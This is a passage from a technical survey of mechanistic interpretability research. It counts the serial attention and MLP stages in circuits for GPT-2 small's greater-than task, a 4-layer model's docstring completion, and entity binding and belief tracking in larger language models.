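These heads attend from the last position to YY. Hanna and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the heads write at the last position, multiplying each head's output by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. The heads raise the logit of YY itself the most. On their own, they would push the model towards "from the year 1732 to the year 1732", which is wrong.

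The MLPs turn this into a comparison. Under the logit lens, MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of exactly the years above YY. MLP 11 raises those of roughly the first 50 years after YY, so it also limits the predicted length of the war. MLP 8 mostly repeats the heads' pattern, which peaks at the start year, and shows no sign of a comparison.

The longest path from the heads to the logits therefore has one attention stage (a head in layers 5 to 8) followed by four MLP stages (MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11).

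Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by giving every path outside it the signal from the 01 sentence. The probability difference was 72.7%, or 89.5% of the original. When they instead corrupted only the circuit, the difference fell to −36.6%, so the model gave more probability to impossible years than to possible ones, even though the rest of the network still received the real start year. Other circuits of similar size and location did badly unless they preserved a complete path from the year through the heads and MLPs to the logits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* rebuilt the circuit and reported a similar result on a sample of 100 sentences, 72% against 84% for the full model.

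### Are the four MLPs really in series?

All four MLPs write to the same residual stream, and each one's output reaches the logits directly. Write $r$ for the residual stream at the last position once the heads have delivered the start year, $f_k$ for the function that the MLP in layer $k$ computes, and $m_k$ for its output. Leaving out normalisation and the attention heads between these layers,

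$$m_8 = f_8(r), \quad m_9 = f_9(r + m_8), \quad m_{10} = f_{10}(r + m_8 + m_9),$$

and so on, and the logits depend on the sum $r + m_8 + m_9 + m_{10} + m_{11}$. Suppose $f_9(r + m_8)$ were almost the same as $f_9(r)$. MLP 9 would then have no use for MLP 8's output, and the two layers would amount to one wider layer that happens to be spread over two floors of the model. The path would exist in the wiring, but the computation would be parallel.

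Hanna and colleagues corrupted an MLP's direct link to the logits in one run and its links to the later MLPs in the circuit in another, to measure how much each route matters.

| MLP | Loss of performance, direct link corrupted | Loss of performance, links to later MLPs corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | not given | no later MLP |

MLP 8 affects the answer mainly through later MLPs, while most of MLP 10's effect is direct. The patching also showed that MLP 10 takes its input mostly from MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP 11 mostly from MLPs 8, 9 and 10. Most of the effect therefore requires at least two MLPs in series, with MLP 8 first and MLP 9 or 10 second.

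The evidence that all four MLPs work in series is weaker. Corrupting the link from MLP 10 to MLP 11 lowers performance by only 16%, and the 39% loss for MLP 8 is consistent with its signal passing through either one later MLP or three. A direct test would remove the long chains and keep the short ones, but the test that gave 89.5% kept every link among the four MLPs. Hanna and colleagues describe MLPs 9, 10 and 11 as computing greater-than "in tandem, and in steps", and the measurements support both parts of that description.

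The neurons within a single MLP work in parallel. Each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 has a fixed pattern of years that it raises or lowers, and the input only sets how strongly the pattern applies. No single neuron can compute greater-than, because the cutoff has to change with the start year and each neuron's pattern is fixed. When Hanna and colleagues patched the neurons one at a time, most had almost no effect. The important ones varied in what they did. For example, the fourth most important neuron raises late years regardless of the start year, while the tenth lowers all years, but only when the start year falls in about the last decade of the century, when few valid answers remain. The sum of the top ten neurons' contributions roughly computes greater-than, and the sum of the top 100 or 200 has a sharper cutoff at the start year.

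A single MLP layer could in principle do the whole comparison, so the task doesn't require four MLPs in series. The heads supply a signal that peaks at the start year YY, which has only 97 possible values. A layer with one neuron per start year, each raising the logits of all later years, would be a complete lookup table and would need only about 3% as many neurons as MLP 10 has.

Hanna and colleagues leave open whether the circuit is a lookup table of this kind. Some of GPT-2 small's mistakes suggest that it is, since a general ability to compare numbers should prevent them. On "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts years after 1732. On "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeats 32 instead of using the circuit, which could solve the problem.

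There is also some evidence of a real number line. The vectors that enter the MLPs lie in order of start year when projected onto two dimensions, and so do the outputs of relevant heads such as 7.10. But deleting those two dimensions hardly changed the model's performance. Erasing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The MLPs must be able to get the start year in some other form, perhaps one that only a nonlinear function can extract.

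### From the tokens to the heads

The path so far starts in the middle of the model. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues extended it back to the input by tracing what the heads read at the YY position. The largest influences on the heads' value vectors are MLPs 0 to 3 and three first-layer heads, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. MLP 0 depends mainly on the tokens. MLPs 1 and 2 each use MLP 0 and head 0.1, and MLP 3 uses MLPs 0 to 2 and head 0.1.

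Because of that exception, the longest chain among the early MLPs is three MLPs long, either 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 2 and 3. Adding the head and the four later MLPs gives eight stages. Another eight-stage path starts at head 0.1 instead of MLP 0 and has two attention stages. The extended circuit scored 71.5%, almost the same as the shorter one.

These early stages may do little that is specific to comparing years. The token vectors for two-digit numbers are mostly in numerical order before any layer has processed them, although 02 to 09 form a separate cluster. Later components would still need to merge that cluster with the other numbers.

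Hanna and colleagues did not trace the inputs to the attention heads' queries. The keys depend on much the same components as the values, but the queries depend on different ones. Corrupting the queries and keys lowered performance by 15% relative to the shorter circuit, because the heads attend to some start years more strongly than to others. In the test of the extended circuit, the queries received uncorrupted input from the whole model. A head in layer 8 forms its query from a residual stream that eight earlier layers have added to, so an important path through a query could be longer than the traced one. When the ACDC developers rebuilt the circuit, they found that a full set of links into these queries would make up more than half of its connections, and they kept only the links from early MLPs.

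The count also changes with the wording of the prompt, even when the correct answer is still a number above YY. The circuit recovers 98.8% of performance on "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on a sentence about a range of prices, but 67.8% on a bare list of rising years ("1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17"). Adding MLP 7 and two more heads raises the list result to 90.3%. The new heads feed MLP 7, which feeds MLP 8, so the list version has six stages from heads to logits, while the sentence version has five.

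*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky et al., 2024) re-examined the greater-than task using transcoders. A transcoder is a trained substitute for an MLP layer. It has more units, called features, than the original layer but uses only a few of them on any input, which makes it easier to identify what each one responds to. The route the paper describes runs from features of MLP 0 through head 9.1 to a few features of MLP 10 that make the model more likely to predict later years.

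That route has three stages, while the longest path in Hanna and colleagues' circuit has eight. Both results can be true, since a short route can carry part of the signal while longer ones carry the rest. But the transcoder route makes it less likely that the greater-than comparison depends on a long chain of MLPs, because a few features in one layer already do a recognisable part of it. The transcoder method doesn't show how the queries are computed, since it treats the attention patterns as fixed.

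### Docstring completion: attention only

A docstring is the text inside a Python function that explains what the function does. One common style gives each argument its own line, starting with ":param" and the argument's name. If a function has the arguments load, size, files and last, and its docstring has already covered load and size, the word after the third ":param" should be "files". *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) reports that a small model gets this right about 75% of the time when the argument names are randomly chosen words.

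A model can solve the task in several ways. It can look up which argument followed "size" in the definition, or it can notice that this is the third ":param" and pick the third argument. It can also rule out names that the docstring has already used. Heimersheim and Janiak are fairly sure that their model uses both of the first two methods to some degree on ordinary docstrings. To study the first one alone, they added arguments to the definition until the other methods no longer gave the right answer. On this harder version the model is right 56% of the time, compared with 17% for a random guess among the names. The count that follows covers only the first method.

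To trace the circuit, the researchers ran the model on corrupted prompts and copied activations from those runs into runs on the original prompt, one position and one head at a time. One corruption replaced "files" in the definition, another replaced the arguments before it, and a third replaced those same arguments in the docstring. Each corruption removes one piece of information, so the heads whose patched outputs damage the answer are the heads that carry that piece.

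Two branches came out of this, and both end at heads 3.0 and 3.6.

| Branch | First head | Second head | Last heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 1.4 copies "size" onto the comma after it | 2.0 copies "size" from the comma onto "files" | 3.0 and 3.6 attend to "files" and copy it to the output |
| Docstring | 0.2 marks the documented "size" as the word after ":param" | 1.4 finds that word from the third ":param" and copies "size" there | 3.0 and 3.6 use "size" to search the definition |

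By the time the last two heads run, the position of "files" in the definition encodes that "size" came before it, and the third ":param" encodes the word "size" itself. The heads use the first piece of information in their keys and the second in their queries. The match makes them attend to "files" about twice as much as to the other arguments, a fairly weak preference that fits the model's modest accuracy. The whole circuit resembles the induction circuit but is larger, and its docstring branch contains an ordinary induction pair, heads 0.2 and 1.4.

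The definition branch takes two moves to label "files" because a comma separates the arguments. A head that attended exactly two tokens back could label it in one move.

### Three levels or four stages

Each branch has three heads in sequence. Heimersheim and Janiak write that the circuit relies on three levels of composition, which matches a count of three attention stages if a head reading the token vectors counts as the first level. Counting only links between heads would give two levels, but their diagram also includes arrows from the tokens. The definition branch uses layers 1, 2 and 3 and the docstring branch uses layers 0, 1 and 3, so the circuit uses all four layers.

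Head 0.5 complicates the count because it has a large effect but barely moves information between positions. It acts on "size" and "files" in the definition and on "size" in the docstring. Patching it changes the logit difference by up to 1.1, while the average logit difference on the harder task is only 0.5. But forcing it to attend only to its own position everywhere in the prompt caused a loss of less than 0.1. It mostly recodes the current token's vector into a form that later heads use.

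AutoCircuit's *Docstring official*, a documentation page for a library of circuit-testing software, lists the circuit's links as Heimersheim defined them, including one from head 0.5 to the values of head 1.4 at "size" in the definition. The longest path therefore runs through heads 0.5, 1.4, 2.0 and 3.0 (or 3.6). This makes four stages, since the counting rule includes every attention head, whatever it does. Head 0.5 is the only one of the four that doesn't move information between tokens, and it has the same role that the first MLP layer probably has in GPT-2 small. Four stages is also the maximum for any path in this model.

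Head 1.2 compares each documented argument with the same name in the definition and makes heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend less to names in the docstring, which are never the right answer. Its effect is small, about 0.12 in logit difference. The longest path through it has three stages (heads 0.5, 1.2 and 3.0), so it doesn't make the circuit's longest path any longer.

Including head 0.4 does not raise the number of stages either. Head 1.4 has to prefer the latest line of the docstring, because both "load" and "size" follow a ":param". Surprisingly, swapping the position vectors of the two words hardly changed where it attends. The position information comes from head 0.4, one stage earlier. Head 0.4 spreads its attention over all earlier tokens, so the share going to the first token shrinks as the text gets longer, and the model uses that share to infer position. Swapping head 0.4's attention patterns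 at the two words reversed head 1.4's preference.

### One head in two places

Head 1.4 does different things in the two branches. At a comma in the definition, it attends to the last few tokens, including the preceding argument. At ":param" in the docstring, it works as an induction head. Heimersheim and Janiak tested this difference with short prompts of the form S A B C S, where S was the same token both times. When S was ":param", or a new line and six spaces, the head attended to A, the word after the first S. When S was a comma, it attended to the current token and a few before it. With most ordinary words as S, it attended to the start of the text, which usually means that a head is inactive. Earlier context also matters, since the head seemed to switch to induction at the last comma in a prompt where an equals sign preceded that comma. This would help with default values such as "size=None",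 where the word just before the comma is not the argument's name.

This double role affects the count of stages because the rule treats a head at each token position as a separate node. Head 1.4 therefore appears as two nodes, neither of which feeds the other. A graph that merges all positions would show a path through four heads, 0.2, 1.4, 2.0 and 3.0, but no signal takes that path. Head 0.2 helps head 1.4 only at the third ":param", and head 2.0 reads from head 1.4 only at the comma. The ACDC paper notes that its graph for this task merges positions and so can't separate the two functions.

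### How much the docstring circuit explains

The circuit's eight main heads are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. When the output of every other head was replaced with its output from a corrupted prompt, the model was right 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% for chance. Heimersheim and Janiak put the circuit's share at up to half of the model's performance. Measured as accuracy above chance, the share is somewhat higher, at $(42 - 17)/(56 - 17)$, or about 64%. Adding head 1.0 raised the accuracy to 48%, and adding heads 0.1 and 2.3 as well raised it to 58%, slightly above the full model. Some heads evidently lower the model's accuracy, since removing just 0.0 and 2.2 from the full model raised it to 72%.

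*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports similar results from an independent test that replaced the other heads' outputs with averages instead. The eight heads scored 54% and the larger set of eleven scored 66%, compared with 60% to 65% for the full model.

These tests all keep every link among the chosen heads. The ACDC paper also tests the circuit with only the links that Heimersheim and Janiak proposed. In that test, the logit difference compares the correct name with the highest-scoring wrong one.

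| Version of the model | Links kept | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 |
| Eight heads with all their links | 464 | −0.62 |
| Proposed links only | 37 | −1.6 |
| Smaller ACDC circuit, tuned for logit difference | 98 | 0.32 |
| Larger ACDC circuit | 258 | 0.58 |

When only the proposed links of the docstring circuit remain, the model usually scores some wrong name above the right one. With only the traced links of the IOI circuit, the model still scores the right name higher. The ACDC developers measured a logit difference of 3.24 for that circuit, against 4.11 for the full model, and the median score that Miller and colleagues found was higher still. The signal does travel along the docstring path, and patching shows that breaking the path harms performance, but the path alone isn't enough to produce the answer. The versions of the docstring circuit that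 work have more links, though their paths can't be longer than four heads either.

ACDC found heads 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6 by itself, which covers the whole definition branch. It missed head 0.2 because the prompts all contain the same ":param" tokens, so swapping activations between prompts doesn't change that head's output. Heimersheim and Janiak identified head 0.2 from a quick extra experiment and its attention pattern, and they are less confident about it. Without it, the docstring branch would have only one confirmed link between heads, from 1.4 to 3.0 and 3.6, so the count of three stages is safer for the definition branch.

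### Why a 3-layer model failed

Heimersheim and Janiak chose the docstring task by searching a collection of code for places where the 4-layer model did much better than a similar 3-layer model, which couldn't do the task. The main path has only three heads and would fit in three layers, so the 3-layer model's failure doesn't show that the task needs four stages.

When readers asked about this, one of the two replied that it seemed to be a coincidence, and that a 3-layer model with more heads or longer vectors would probably learn the task. Neel Nanda, who trained the models, similarly suggested that the 3-layer model may have had too little data or capacity, even if three layers were enough in principle. The models had seen only 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python code, and their residual stream has 512 dimensions. Heimersheim and Janiak later found that otherwise identical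 3-layer models with MLP layers could do the task. They also had some early success in finding similar circuits in 3- and 4-layer models with MLPs.

The 3-layer models with MLPs succeed, so the task does not need four attention layers. Their success is weaker evidence that capacity was the problem, because MLP layers add both capacity and depth. A 3-layer model has at most three serial stages without MLPs and up to six with them. In the 4-layer model, head 0.5 recodes tokens before three other heads move them, which uses all four layers. A 3-layer attention-only model has too few layers for that sequence, but a 3-layer model with MLPs could do the recoding in an MLP. Testing a wider 3-layer model without MLPs would show whether capacity or depth was the problem, but the paper only gives a prediction for that model.

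How the task was found also matters, because a search for cases where a deeper model beats a shallower one will turn up both tasks that need the extra layer and tasks that the shallower model happened not to learn.

### The two tallies

| Number | Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | Docstring (4-layer attention-only model) |
|---|---|---|
| Functional steps | 2 (fetch the start year, raise later years) | 3 (find the last documented argument, find it in the definition, output the next one) |
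| Attention stages | 1, or 2 on a path that starts at head 0.1 | 4 with head 0.5; 3 that move information between tokens |
| All stages | 5 from the heads to the logits and 8 from the tokens, with untraced queries; 3 on the transcoder route | 4 |
| Width | 7 heads that fetch the year, then one MLP per stage with thousands of neurons | 1 head at most stages, 2 at the last |
| Layer span | Layers 5 to 11 of 0 to 11; all 12 layers when traced to the tokens | All 4 layers |
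| Share of behaviour explained | 89.5% of the probability difference | 42% accuracy against 56% for the full model; the proposed links alone favour a wrong name |

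## Causal experiments on how models bind entities to attributes

The circuits counted so far come from models with 4 to 12 layers. In larger models, instead of tracing every head, researchers often look for which intermediate results the model has computed by a certain layer and at which tokens it stores them. Much of this research concerns binding, or keeping track of which attribute goes with which entity. Given "The apple is in box A, the key is in box B. Box B contains the", a model should predict "key". Both objects appear in the text, so the model has to connect the second "B" to the first one, and the first one to the key.

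### Swapping a variable between two prompts

The main tool is the interchange intervention. Suppose a researcher thinks that before the model answers, it stores at the last word ("the") which box the question is about, in this case the second. The researcher also runs the model on "The pen is in box C, the cup is in box D. Box C contains the", where the question is about the first box and the answer is "pen". They copy the last word's residual stream at some layer from this run into the original run, then run the remaining layers.

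The model should now answer "apple", the object in the first box of the original text, if the copied vector holds the order of the box, and "pen" if the vector already holds the answer. "Apple" is stronger evidence because neither prompt gives that answer by itself. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

An interchange intervention often replaces the whole residual stream at a token, while path patching tests a single link. The intervention gives good evidence about what is stored at that token, but it doesn't identify the heads and MLP layers that produced that information.

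### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, worked mainly with LLaMA-30b, which has 60 layers. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and the model has to name Bob's city. They proposed that the model marks each pair with a binding ID, a vector that it adds to the representations of both members of the pair. In the box example, "A" and "apple" would carry one ID, and "B" and "key" another. For entity $e$ and attribute $a$ in pair number $k$, the stored representations would be

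$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The $f$ terms encode the identity of the entity or attribute, and the $b$ terms encode which pair it belongs to. To answer a question about an entity, the model retrieves the attribute with the matching ID.

If the formula is right, a researcher can change the pairing without changing the words. To estimate the difference between the two IDs, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between second-pair and first-pair representations over 500 samples, which cancels out the particular names and countries. They then swapped the attributes' IDs by adding this difference to the first attribute's representation and subtracting it from the second's. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, as expected if the model now pairs Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the entities' IDs instead had the same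 effect. Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The IDs also seem fairly general. With three pairs in the prompt, ID vectors estimated from questions about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own vectors and 33% for guessing. The binding ID also doesn't depend on the words' positions in the text, because the answers barely changed when Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information to move the two entities past each other.

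These experiments don't establish how many stages binding takes. Each intervention replaced a token's vectors at every layer at once, so it can't show at which layer the ID appears, and Feng and Steinhardt note that they studied what the context representations store, not how the model constructs them. Taken literally, their account would require at least three attention stages in the box example. The second "B" gets the ID from the first "B", the last word gets it from the second "B", and the model then uses the ID to retrieve "key" at the last word. They also found a question-answering task where the model binds entities to attributes without using binding IDs.

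### Four groups of heads in Llama-7B

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, identified the components that do this in Llama-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. Their prompts had the form of the box example but listed seven boxes. They used path patching backward from the logits, as was done for the IOI circuit, and then removed heads that contributed little. The final circuit has four groups of heads.

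| Group | Acts at | Role | Heads | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | first "B" | collect information from their own clause | 5 | 8 to 12 |
| Position detectors | second "B" | pick up the position of the right object | 20 | 1 to 13 |
| Position transmitters | "the" | bring that position to the last word | 7 | 11 to 19 |
| Value fetchers | "the" | attend to "key" and copy it to the output | 40 | 14 to 29 |

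The structure readers supply the position detectors' values, the detectors supply the transmitters' values, and the transmitters change the fetchers' queries. The longest path therefore has four attention stages. Heads 8.21, 10.3, 14.27 and 21.3, one from each group, could form such a chain because they are in successively later layers.

Described in words, the algorithm also has four steps: bind the key to its box, form a pointer to the key, follow the pointer, and fetch the word. But these steps don't match the four stages one to one. Forming the pointer takes two stages, because the detectors compute it at the second "B" and the transmitters then have to move it. Following the pointer and fetching the word together take only one, because a value fetcher does both, just as an induction head finds a match and copies the next token.

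Prakash and colleagues tested what the heads carry by swapping their outputs between prompts designed to separate the object, the box label and the object's position. All 40 value fetchers carried the object. Fourteen of the 20 detectors and five of the seven transmitters carried its position. This position information is much like the pointer that directs the name movers in GPT-2 small. The structure readers didn't clearly carry any of the three.

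The structure readers, the first of the four stages, matter least. Removing them from the full model lowered its accuracy from 66% to 58%, while removing the detectors lowered it to 4%, the transmitters to 23%, and the fetchers to 19%. Eight of the 20 detectors are also in layer 8 or below, too early to receive input from the structure readers. Much of the signal could therefore pass through only three attention stages.

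The path could also be longer. The value fetchers are spread over 12 layers and all act at the last word, so later ones could depend on earlier ones. Prakash and colleagues describe the links between groups of heads but not those within a group. They also kept all MLP layers in the circuit without tracing them. A path through four heads could include up to 32 MLP layers, making 36 stages in total.

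When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, accuracy stayed at 66%, the same as for the full model. Random guessing among the seven objects would give 14%. However, removing the value fetchers reduced accuracy to 19% in the full model and 0% in the circuit, so heads outside the circuit can perform some of the value fetchers' function.

The same four groups of heads appear in fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both fine-tuned on arithmetic, were right 82% of the time. The original circuit alone reached 73% in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B. A new search in each model found 175 heads instead of 72, arranged in the same four groups at the same tokens. Copying the fetchers' outputs from these models into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to theirs. Fine-tuning seems to have improved the existing stages, especially the last, without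 adding one.

The growth from 72 heads to 175 is weaker evidence that training made the circuit wider. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't provide a cutoff, and Prakash and colleagues started with 90 heads in Llama-7B and 200 in the other models. When they ran Llama-7B with only the 175 heads from Goat-7B's circuit, accuracy was 77%, higher than with all of Llama-7B's heads running. Many of the extra heads could evidently help with the task before the arithmetic training.

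### Lookbacks and belief tracking

A later paper, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), used stories in which characters may not know what others have done. It studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and also tested a smaller and a larger model. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The containers correspond to the boxes in the earlier example, and the drinks to the apple and the key. If a character hasn't seen what is in a container, the right answer is "unknown". The model was right about 95% of the time, and the experiments used stories that it answered correctly.

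The researchers found a repeated pattern that they call a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information, such as "second container", to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token is called the address, and it sits next to the payload, the information to be retrieved. The copy at the later token is called the pointer. An attention head at the later token uses the pointer in its query, finds the matching address among the keys, and retrieves the payload. In an induction circuit, only the address is a copy, because the head's query uses the later token's own identity.

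The references in these stories are ordering IDs, which record whether a character, container or drink is the first or second of its kind. The model answers in two lookbacks. In the binding lookback, the last token holds a pointer for Carla and the cup, attends to the matching address at "coffee", and retrieves coffee's ordering ID, "second drink". In the answer lookback, the last token uses that ID as a new pointer, attends to "coffee" again and retrieves the word.

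The clearest evidence for the second lookback comes from an experiment with two stories. The answer to the original story is "coffee", its second drink. The other story reverses the order of the characters and containers and has new drinks, so its answer is "tea", its first drink. When Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's vector from the other story's run into the original run at a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink of the original story. When they copied it at a layer after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. So the last token holds a pointer to the answer up to about layer 52 and the answer itself from about layer 56. Similar swaps located the other variables.

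| Variable | Where the model stores it | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the character and container | their own words in the story | 20 to 34 |
| The same order as an address, with the drink's order as payload | the drink | 33 to 38 |
| The same order as a pointer | the character and container in the question, then the last token | at the last token by 34 |
| Order of the right drink | last token | 34 to 52 |
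| The drink itself | last token | from 56 |

The longest route moves information between tokens four times: from the story's "Carla" to the question's "Carla", from there to the last token, and then through the two lookbacks. It therefore has at least four attention stages, the same number as in Llama-7B. Questions about beliefs don't add a stage in these stories, because the model uses the binding it would need for an ordinary question, with two references (character and container) instead of one.

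When a story says that one character can observe the other, the model uses a third lookback, which gives the observing character access to what the other one did. Swapping the vectors at the sentence about observation changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink in layers 10 to 23. Swapping the vectors at the question and answer tokens had the same effect after layer 31. Between those layers, only swapping both sets of vectors changed the answer, as we would expect if the address and the pointer must match.

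The payload of this third lookback is uncertain, but Prakash and colleagues think it is probably the ordering ID of the observed character, which the binding lookback then uses. If so, the longest path has five steps: the model brings the characters' order to the sentence about observation, copies a pointer to the question, follows the pointer, does the binding lookback, and does the answer lookback. Tracking what one character has seen would then lengthen the path by repeating the same operation, because each lookback needs the result of the one before.

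*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) distinguishes the entity from the context in which a fact holds, such as someone's belief. It reports that companion work found the lookback and an index for this context to be two stages of one mechanism. If the model has to compute the index before the lookback can use it, the index would also lengthen the path.

### What a range of layers can show

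The layer ranges reveal much less about the number of serial stages than they seem to. A variable present at layer 20 of 80 could come from a single attention head or from a chain of 40 heads and MLP layers. The order of the correct drink stays at the last token from layer 34 to layer 52, but those 18 layers may just leave it in the residual stream.

Intervention results still bound the number of serial stages. If a variable moves from one token to another, at least one attention stage has moved it. If the model has a pointer at one layer and the answer four layers later, at most a few attention stages can lie between them. The final fetch in Llama-3-70B-Instruct therefore takes only a few stages, but producing the ordering IDs could take many.

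The limits of a layer range also depend on the experiment. The test that swapped both the character's and the container's order worked from layer 20 on, but in an appendix Prakash and colleagues treat the character's order as in place by about layer 15. A range shows where a particular swap succeeds, which can differ from where the model first computes the variable. In Llama-7B, by contrast, the researchers identified heads and the links between them, so the count of four is based on components as well as variables.

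### Position, word and pointer

Most of these experiments used two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used up to 20 pairs and found that position alone doesn't explain how models answer. It tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found three mechanisms in all of them.

For "Box B contains the", the positional mechanism works out that B is in the second clause and fetches the object from that clause. The lexical mechanism searches for a token that has stored the word from the question. It fails here because "key" comes before "B" and attention only reads backward, so "key" can't store anything about B. It can answer the reverse question, "Which box is the key in?", because the first "B" can store "key". The reflexive mechanism instead uses a pointer that comes from "key" itself. The model copies this pointer to the first "B", retrieves it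 when the question mentions B, and follows it back to "key".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts for which the three mechanisms predict three different answers. They copied the last token's vector from one prompt to the other at the last layer before the model fetches the answer (layer 18 of 26 in gemma-2-2b-it). Position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group in the list. For groups in the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others were objects from neighbouring groups.

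The reflexive pointer is hard to distinguish from the answer because both lead the model to output the same word. The researchers therefore used a second prompt whose answer didn't appear in the original text. Copying the vector at layer 18 did not make the model output that answer, but copying it at layer 19 did. So at layer 18 the vector must hold a pointer, which works only if its target is in the text. The tests of Llama-7B also used second prompts with new objects, so they would have missed such a pointer, and the structure readers might carry one.

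A simple formula predicts how the three signals combine. If they point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score of the object in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

The first term is a bell curve around the position, and its width $\sigma$ is greater for groups in the middle. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group. After an intervention, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to gemma-2-2b-it's, on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. A version that always chose the group at the indicated position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

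### Parallel routes of different lengths

The mechanisms need different numbers of stages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues traced the reflexive one in gemma-2-2b-it by blocking attention between certain tokens. In layers 8 to 12, blocking the question's box name from attending to its earlier mention and the token after that mention lowered accuracy to 6%. In layers 11 to 16, blocking the last token from attending to the question's box or object lowered accuracy from 98% to 37%. The fetch comes after layer 18. With the initial copy from "key" to the first "B", this makes four attention stages, which follow the same route between tokens as the four groups in Llama-7B.

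The lexical mechanism is shorter. On questions that it can answer, the model was still 90% accurate when the question's object couldn't attend to any of the listed objects or boxes at any layer, so the model doesn't need to retrieve anything from the object's earlier mention first. The last token can take "key" from the question and then attend to the "B" where the model stored "key", which takes two attention stages, the same number as an induction circuit.

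Several mechanisms operating at once are therefore evidence of width, meaning parallel routes. In gemma-2-2b-it, all three signals are present at the last token in layers 16 to 18, and a sum describes their effects well. None of them depends on another's output. But the experiments separate signals rather than heads, and a single head could carry more than one signal, so they don't give a count of parallel components comparable to the 40 value fetchers in Llama-7B.

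The signals also affect one another. When the lexical and positional signals point to nearby groups, the lexical effect grows and the positional effect shrinks. A nearby reflexive signal suppresses the lexical effect. These interactions could mean that one mechanism feeds another, which would add stages. They could also occur within a single fetching head, since more attention to one token leaves less for the others.

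The box example is also simple because nothing moves after the first sentence. If the text went on to move the key from box to box, a model that updated its record after each move might need a longer chain of steps with each move. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) suggests that the models tested instead tend to gather the relevant parts of the text and work out a box's contents when the question names that box. If they gather those parts in parallel, extra moves would add parallel work without necessarily adding serial steps.

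### The tally for binding

The attention stages for Llama-7B come from traced heads. For the other three models, they are inferred from how information moves between tokens.

| Number | LLaMA-30b (binding IDs) | Llama-7B (boxes) | Llama-3-70B-Instruct (beliefs) | gemma-2-2b-it (mixed retrieval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional steps | 3 (mark the pairs, match the ID, output the attribute) | 4 (bind, form a pointer, follow it, fetch the word) | 4 (bind, form a pointer, find the drink's order, fetch the drink), plus 1 if a character observes another | 4 (bind, form a pointer, follow it, fetch the word) |
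| Attention stages | At least 3 | 4, or 3 without the structure readers | At least 4; probably at least 5 if a character observes another | 4 for reflexive retrieval, 2 for lexical |
| All stages | Unknown | At least 4, and at most 36 on a path with four heads | Unknown, at least 4 | Unknown, at least 4 on the reflexive route |
| Width | Unknown | 5, 20, 7 and 40 heads | Unknown in heads; 2 references side by side | Unknown in heads; 3 signals side by side |
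| Layer span | Unknown, out of 60 layers | Layers 1 to 29 of 0 to 31 | About layers 20 to 56 of 80, or from 10 if a character observes another | About layers 6 to 19 of 26 |
| Share of behaviour explained | Swapping IDs lowers accuracy from at least 99% to 3% or less | All of the full model's 66% accuracy | Swapping the final answer works in all 80 cases | Similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities |

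## Attribution graphs of multi-step answers

The binding experiments located variables such as the order of a drink, but mostly not the components that computed them. An attribution graph is more detailed, showing which concepts a model activates on the way to its next token for one prompt and how strongly each concept affects the others. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024 that is far more capable than GPT-2 small. The method merges some serial stages and leaves out others, so the length of the longest path through a graph may not equal the number of stages.

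### Building an attribution graph

Attribution graphs represent these concepts by transcoder features, like those in the later study of the greater-than task. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ stands for the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, the substitute for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

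$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}.$$

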